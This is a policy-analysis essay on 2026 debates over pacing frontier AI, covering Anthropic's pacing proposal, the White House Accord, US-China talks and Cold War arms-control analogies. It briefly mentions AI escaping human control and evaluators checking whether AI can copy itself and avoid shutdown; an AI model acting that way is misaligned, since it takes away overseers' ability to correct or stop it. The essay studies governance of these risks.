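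Some of Amodei's arguments support Karpf. He promised that companies would not lose their "commercial advantage" through coordinated pacing, and in November he described how a reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits and sometimes customers. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 on the morning it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading proves very little, but there is no sign yet that investors have punished Amodei for slowing down.

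Other details fit Karpf's theory less well. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would restrict the leading company most and give the others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he thinks obeying a federal AI law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to ask for either.

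The Cold War cases suggest watching whether Amodei keeps his position once it requires serious sacrifice. Butler cancelled his own command's weapons, and Reagan ignored the disdain of his allies. Anthropic has so far delayed one model by six weeks, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that delay it would have needed anyway.

### Pressure from staff

Amodei also had his employees to consider. In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter. Stan (2026) counted over 1,100 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. News outlets presented the letter as a demand to slow down, for example in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

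The letter itself, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but said each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to do so alone. Eventually 1,171 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

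Four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, drew wide attention by warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, echoed the warning. Rival companies are eager to hire such researchers, so an AI company can't safely ignore what they think.

Staff pressure may explain why the essay appeared when it did and why Amodei borrowed the letter's title. It explains his change of position less well, because he had signed the letter and its reasoning was much the same as his. He was also reacting to the same events that summer as the employees were, so timing alone can't show whether the employees persuaded him.

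### Altman, Musk and the evaluators

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. In his message, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators too. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

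Agreeing required little of them, since no company had to slow down until the others did. The promise about evaluators was easier to check, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to keep it. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's update on independent evaluators says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, which can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

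Musk has promised less. Reuters reported in December that SpaceX was one of six companies that had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can do the job. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors to be there. Evaluators at Anthropic would either depend on its money or earn far less than the employees they work beside, and he expects many of them to eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, is a better comparison.

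Amodei had conceded part of the problem. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) highlights his remark that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His November proposal to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement answers Karpf's point about government backing, but Karpf's doubts about money and careers would remain even if Congress passed it.

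### A Cold War script or a gift to China

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the state-run Global Times also gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise it. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

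Xiang described the plan accurately, whatever Beijing's motives for publicising his view. Anthropic argues that talks go best from a position of strength, which is also how Reagan's admirers explain the INF Treaty. But Reagan offered to give up his Pershing missiles if the Soviets gave up their equivalent missiles. Amodei wants cooperation while keeping the chip controls, so Beijing has less to gain by agreeing.

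Critics on the other side thought Amodei was too soft. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, preferred the instincts of President Trump, who was stressing the need to win. Amodei's reply is to cap the slowdown so that American companies never slow enough to lose their lead. The cap works only if someone can measure that lead, and estimates of it are rough.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that an American lead could itself be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI. Schmidt and his co-authors expected rivals to respond similarly to a bid for superintelligence. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey whichever government owns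 it. This criticism is a little unfair because Amodei considered both possibilities, though he used each as an argument for staying ahead.

Because of the cap, Amodei's support for slowing down could end without any change in his beliefs. If the American lead, which Schmidt estimated in October at about six months, disappeared, Amodei's rule would not allow an American slowdown unless China agreed to slow down too.

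## The Trump administration's shift in 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". Fifteen days later he hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a promise to let outsiders check their safety work. By early November he was saying he didn't mind guardrails.

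Trump's turn in office was less sudden than it looks. His administration had taken its toughest step against an AI company in June, three months before he called the danger a hoax, and most of what it has done since is voluntary. He has changed his tone and some of his tactics, but there is much less evidence that he has accepted restraint.

### The ban came first

Trump began his second term by revoking President Biden's executive order on AI oversight. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race to win, and told agencies to remove rules that slowed the technology and to help get data centres built faster. It also recommended that officials work with companies to test the most capable models for national security risks such as cyberattacks, so the administration's plan for winning the race included some government testing from the start.

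Trump issued a fuller order of his own in June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was licensing in practice. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models have reason to fear similar treatment if they refuse a voluntary request.

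The reason for the ban is less clear. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had been trying to label Anthropic a security risk, so the ban may have stemmed partly from a wider dispute with the company. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were also worried about the models.

Trump treated his record with Anthropic as proof that nobody else needed to regulate AI. In his September posts, he said his administration had already stopped the company "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He objected to rules and to the people asking for them, but not to controlling AI companies himself, case by case.

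### Two weeks in September

On the day of the posts, Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). That night Trump spoke to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives.

On 13 September, Johnson told CNN that Congress must resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" because China would then overtake the United States (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). On 15 September he repeated the point to reporters and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. But he also said "I think you need independent auditors" and asked developers for transparency. He added that he and Trump were summoning the companies' executives to the White House (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium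 on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

The meeting that produced the Accord was being planned within a day of the hoax posts, and a leading opponent of a slowdown had already described much of what the companies would sign. The Accord could therefore have happened without either man changing his mind about the danger of AI in those two weeks.

In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. (Trump ordered the government that day to start calling all AI "Super Intelligence".) Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it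 creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

The Accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which let the signatories read it in opposite ways. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an investor and Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, suggesting that the job was finished. Johnson called the gathering one of the most historic ever held (Turton, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

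On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Two months later the White House set deadlines for the Accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

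Trump's own statements changed less than these events suggest. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are consistent if by "guardrails" he meant the kind in the Accord.

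### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September, between the hoax posts and the Accord. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), points out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

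A week later Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders still agreed on minimum guardrails for managing AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its summary doesn't describe the guardrails.

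Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi and Biden's November 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on. The agreement may also require little new of Washington, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required human judgment over the use of force.

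### Bessent's two messages

Bessent is the best person in the administration to examine for a turn toward restraint, because he has both defended the AI race and negotiated with Beijing. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he went further, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). On 15 September he told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

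The next day Curi and Caputo reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, and he spent the following weekend negotiating the incident channel. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, as Lawder and Freifeld reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

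Bessent added cooperation to his position without becoming any less committed to competition. In Nye's terms, this is simple learning at most. Someone committed to the AI race can still want a hotline, because it makes racing safer without requiring him to slow down.

Trump's standing as a hawk is doubtful. He talks constantly about beating China, but he met Xi three times in 2026, and his administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to Chinese buyers. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of Indeed who sits on the board of a political action committee that supports AI guardrails, calls the China argument "a self-serving con." In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), he argues that officials who feared China would not arm it, and that many of the people pushing for speed have money in the industry.

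Defenders of the chip sales say the sales keep China dependent on American technology, so selling chips doesn't prove that the officials are insincere. Hyams also argues that Chinese companies would probably slow down if American ones did, because they own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and advance partly by copying American models. He may well be right, but a follower that copies can still close the gap when the leader slows, and Johnson and Bessent care about that gap.

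The administration tightened its limits on chip exports again just before Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on relations with Beijing. They were Trump's most hawkish move that autumn.

### Why the tone changed

By 22 September, reports of several similar incidents had followed the Hugging Face attack. Basu describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of safety failures yet. It is hard to imagine the companies and the president signing it if nothing had gone wrong that year.

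But Trump had already heard the same news by 14 September, when he called the fears a hoax, so it didn't persuade him on its own. No one has reported that a classified briefing changed his mind in the next two weeks. The incidents probably explain why the White House had to respond, but they don't explain why its response was so light.

AI had become a political liability by the time of the Accord, five weeks before the midterm elections. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

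They were mostly bothered by electricity bills, water and air pollution, which a safety audit at OpenAI does not address. Trump also first responded to the pressure by attacking it, accusing Democrats of stoking the panic and saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. The deadlines came in December, after the elections, which is slight evidence against the theory that the Accord was only for the campaign. The elections may still have made a friendly signing ceremony in September more attractive.

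Trump's coalition is split over AI between technology investors and executives, such as Sacks and Huang, and populists, such as Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm, and he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season. Bannon signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. The populists had already won a fight over AI that July. After Bannon and others campaigned against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it from a budget bill.

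Bannon is a China hawk who wants limits on AI, but he did not turn toward restraint after supporting the AI race. His programme had been attacking the technology since 2021. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs a group called Humans First, is closer to the party's centre. In September she asked for guardrails that protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race". Johnson could have said the same, and the Accord fits her request about as well as it fits his.

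The coalition explanation best accounts for the form of the Accord, which gave people worried about AI a public promise and left the investors free to build as fast as they liked. Trump stopped roughly where his allies wanted him to, as this explanation predicts.

*Bargaining with China.* Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, and Trump wanted trade deals. The September visit also produced lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump could offer an incident channel without giving up much. Bargaining could explain the channel and the dialogue, and why Trump lost some interest in the subject once Xi had gone home. It can't explain the Accord, which requires nothing of China. If Trump was trading AI talks for something bigger,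 he didn't get much for them. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought he had gained little from the three summits.

None of this is much evidence that the change is spreading among hawks. It would be a good sign if a Republican in Congress who had opposed limits on AI for the sake of the race came to support them, but there is no well-documented case yet. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri comes closest. He wants to cut China off from American AI, and in September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation before deploying them. But the same two senators had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, so Hawley, like Bannon, didn't change his position in 2026.

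### What Trump believes

There is no good public evidence of what Trump privately thinks about the danger. The public record contains his posts, interviews and remarks to reporters, all made for an audience, but nothing like Reagan's diary. An anonymous source quoted by ABC News said Trump met Sam Altman of OpenAI in the week before the hoax posts, but didn't disclose what either man said about risk.

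Basu thinks that Trump has favoured racing ahead from the start, but that by September he had come to see the AI boom more strongly as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history. That view would give him a strong motive to call the danger a hoax, whatever he believed. It could also lead him to back safety measures that carried his name, as the Accord did, so neither calling the danger a hoax nor supporting the Accord is good evidence of his beliefs.

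His administration's actions are slightly better evidence. It pulled two advanced models off the market in June and put the director of national intelligence in charge of the subject in October. It would have had little reason to do either if it thought such models were harmless. Somebody in the administration, who may or may not be Trump, takes at least the risks of hacking and foreign access seriously. A person can do that without believing that AI could escape human control.

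The evidence so far suggests only a small change in Trump's public position. He went from saying he was the only guardrail AI needed to endorsing promises that companies made in his presence. He has not backed a slower pace for frontier AI or said he would accept a smaller lead over China.

### Who is bound

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it binds | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Order on early access to models | Federal agencies; companies take part voluntarily | A new executive order |
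| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Anthropic, by law | It ended on 1 July |
| Late September | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Neither country, since it isn't a treaty | Either side stops answering |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Nobody, in law | A signatory or Trump drops it |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | The officials assigned to it | Trump dissolves it |
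| November | Humans in military decisions that use AI | Neither country, on what Bessent described | A later statement by either leader |
| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | Six companies, by their own promise | The companies miss them, or the White House stops asking |

Only the June ban legally stopped an American company from offering its models, and it lasted 19 days. Trump could undo almost everything else by making a statement or signing an order, as he undid Biden's order in 2025.

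While Trump supports them, the voluntary steps may be stronger than they look. Commerce has shown that it can pull a model from the market, so a company that refused to hire an auditor would be taking a risk. But that threat depends on the president's mood, and outsiders can't tell what the government is asking for in return for leaving companies alone. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

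A law would be harder to reverse. When the companies signed the Accord, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The December deadlines still depend on the companies keeping their promises. If auditors are at work in January, a finding that embarrassed a signatory would test how much Trump is prepared to enforce.

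## Where AI differs from the nuclear cases

Some hawks turned against the nuclear arms race, so some of today's AI hawks may turn against the AI race. This is an argument from analogy, and it needs five premises:

1. People who shape AI policy will meet evidence of danger comparable to what nuclear officials had.
2. Exposure to that evidence will change their minds.
3. Leaving office will free them to speak.
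4. A rival will reciprocate if the United States accepts limits.
5. Each side will be able to check that the other is keeping to the limits.

The Cold War record already counts against two of these, because neither a frightening experience nor retirement was necessary or sufficient for a turn toward restraint. AI adds further problems, but hawks also have smaller AI failures to learn from, which they never had with nuclear deterrence.

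### Known effects and disputed odds

After August 1945, officials knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. They still disagreed about how likely a war was and how many people would survive it, and the war planners in Omaha never calculated the effects of fire. With AI, experts disagree even about what losing control would look like, as well as how likely it is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some of the most recent estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, among others, how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the experts' median estimates were 0.08 per cent with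 slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress.

The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seem far more pessimistic. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The two groups probably disagree less than this suggests, because MIT's list includes fraud and loss of privacy, which could be catastrophic without killing 800 million people. But senators can still cite a panel of experts to support either alarm or reassurance.

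AI's smaller failures strengthen the analogy. Nuclear deterrence never failed as visibly as the Vietnam War did, but AI has already failed in public, in the Hugging Face attack, and forecasters expect worse. The institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. If such an event happens, both groups thought there was an even chance of it coming by 2035. Multiplying these medians, which is a rough method, gives about a one in three chance by 2035.

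Policymakers may therefore get better evidence about AI than nuclear officials ever got about deterrence, but that evidence may not favor restraint. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If a foreign government is behind a cyberattack, a hawk can easily take it as a reason to develop AI faster.

### Experiments on changing minds

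*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which people tried to persuade one another. About 170 people took part, half superforecasters and half specialists in the risks under discussion, and they debated 59 questions. Each person first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of the same type, and finally argued in a mixed group and forecast again. According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 9 per cent. They disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their views.

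The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group that discussed only AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates.

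Both groups changed their estimates by a fifth, but the worried group started much higher, so it accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points. The final estimates were still more than a hundredfold apart. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. But the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

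A hypothetical example shows why the figure is so low. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 per cent and sees a 10 per cent chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. If they did, she would raise her estimate to 0.6 per cent. If they find nothing, she should lower it to about 0.07 per cent, so that her two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, still average 0.12 per cent. Even after a fivefold increase, her estimate would be below 1 per cent, so she might support more testing but probably not a halt.

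People new to the subject of AI risk are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

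Many members of Congress are probably closer to the newcomers than to the experts, which is encouraging for campaigners. But these newcomers had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and they took the second survey right after it. Nobody knows what they thought a month later, or what they would have thought if their party had told them the opposite.

Long arguments between experts often end less clearly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

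The newest evidence comes from spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts and superforecasters a question they had answered nine months earlier. It asked them how much AI would change society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of respondents stayed within one point of their first answer. The question was about impact, which can be good or bad, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more fear.

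None of these experiments studied hawks in office, and the panels had closed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The experiments suggest that briefings and debates alone will change few informed minds. In the 2023 study, both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The four statesmen's joint article of 2007 may have worked partly because it showed other hawks that their peers had changed their minds.

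### Retiring into the industry

Butler lost friends by speaking out after he retired, whereas a security official who leaves government today may get a job at an AI company. Paul Nakasone retired as director of the National Security Agency in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, went on to lead national security policy at Anthropic.

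Two examples are too few to show how common the move is, and weapons contractors also hired retired officers during the Cold War. But a former official who owns shares in an AI company, or hopes to work for one, has a financial reason to be careful about what they say. That reason doesn't necessarily favour speed, since someone at Anthropic can now call for pacing without contradicting the chief executive. It still makes public statements harder to interpret. The most informative will be those that could cost the speaker's new employer money.

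Private ownership also limits what a convert can do while still in government. Butler could cancel $40 billion of weapons programmes because he had authority over them. No general has that authority over a frontier AI programme. Lawfare reports that businesses paid for 75 per cent of American research and development in 2024 and the federal government for 19 per cent. Federal purchases account for less than 1 per cent of sales at companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

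Presidents won support for nuclear treaties by promising weapons programmes, but the government has less to offer AI companies because it is a small customer. Some of what the companies want would also weaken other limits. Chipmakers, for example, would like looser export controls because they sell so much to China, which accounted for more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

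The government can still restrict access to a model, as it showed in June, and it could make a voluntary slowdown easier or harder. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies would need Washington to remove legal barriers to coordination and impose the slowdown on any company that refused to join. Some argue that the president could instead use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

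### Would China answer?

Reagan got his treaty because Gorbachev accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Chinese officials may draw a different lesson from that history. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

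Beall's history is a little too pessimistic, because the two superpowers signed the test ban within a year of the crisis. But the reply shows how an American appeal to the nuclear precedent can backfire, since anyone who thinks arms control helped defeat Moscow will suspect that an invitation to repeat it is a trap.

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this response reflects the US-China rivalry more than a permanent position, and that it could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Beijing has sometimes been keener than Washington on talks. It announced the new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

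Sceptics can point to the only previous round of official talks, in Geneva in 2024. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that China sent a delegation led by Foreign Ministry bureaucrats instead of technical experts, and that the talks achieved little. The agreements of autumn 2026 were also thin. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observes that neither government has explained how it will keep humans involved in military AI decisions.

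Proposals for a bigger arrangement differ mainly in how much they ask of Beijing:

- Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests "AI safety in parallel", a modest alternative to a treaty.
- Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want both countries to slow down. They think China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China and trade that threat away for mutual pacing.
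- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research, while people kept access to today's safe applications.

If China won't accept second place, Amodei's plan offers it little. But Goldstein and Salib's own plan needs a president who will put heavy pressure on China and then stop when Beijing agrees to a deal. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, supports the pressure but doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith. He would limit the talks to a few topics and keep up maximum pressure through export controls. If Chinese officials expect the pressure to continue whatever they do, they have no reason to make a deal.

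If Vagle (2026) is right, the United States could slow down for a while without a reciprocal agreement. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* argues that people who think pacing would hand China the race misjudge what China can do, much as American politicians in the late 1950s warned of a Soviet missile lead that turned out not to exist. But the American lead may be smaller this time. Kennedy's government discovered that it had far more missiles than Moscow, while Schmidt puts the American lead in AI at about six months.

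Slowing down could also be risky. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when each government has to guess what the other has. She argues that a faster, more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but governments that think they are in a race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

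### A promise not to use the lead

Under another group of proposals, the United States could build powerful AI but would promise not to use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this restraint, although it is less restrictive than limiting the technology itself. They worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way on everything indefinitely.

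A promise is credible if whoever makes it would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Patell and Guest see two obstacles to a credible American promise. A promise worth keeping today may not be once AI has made the United States far stronger, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous. The country's leaders may also be replaced, or may want different things once they have that power. A Chinese official would therefore be right to ask how long any president's promise will last. American voters also might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

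They answer that the promise may only have to reduce a rival's fear a little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If Beijing would go to war at 8 per cent, Washington only has to lower the chance of use from 40 to 30 per cent, which cuts the overall risk to 7.5 per cent. If Beijing were certain of the first two, Washington would have to lower the chance of use to below 8 per cent. Reassurance is therefore more likely to work early, while rivals still doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage.

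Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Kreps and Brundage, adds that reputations change slowly and that foreigners tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. The United States could reassure China by leaving its own data centres open to attack, as Schmidt and his co-authors suggested, but that would conflict with protecting them.

### Counting chips

Cold War negotiators set limits on things they could observe, which is why Nitze preferred limits on throw-weight to limits on warheads. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited tests that each side could detect from a distance, but not those that were harder to detect.

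Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the same collection, that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that serve few other purposes. Military and civilian AI can run on the same machines and do nearly the same things, so an inspector who got close enough to tell them apart would also see commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military systems recognisably different, for example by using separate hardware. This might help control weapons, but it would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous civilian model.

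Chips are the obvious thing to count, since frontier AI needs huge numbers of them and large data centres are hard to hide. But a count shows only how much computing a country could do, not whether it is training a new model or running a chatbot. Better methods also get more out of the same chips, so a limit on the scale of training would become less restrictive over time unless negotiators kept lowering it or also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

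Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to check, because inspectors couldn't tell from outside a building whether a company is using its newest model to improve the next one. They would need to see internal records. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Inspectors would also need a clear definition of the limit, and Leicht notes that the industry has not yet agreed on what "paced" development means.

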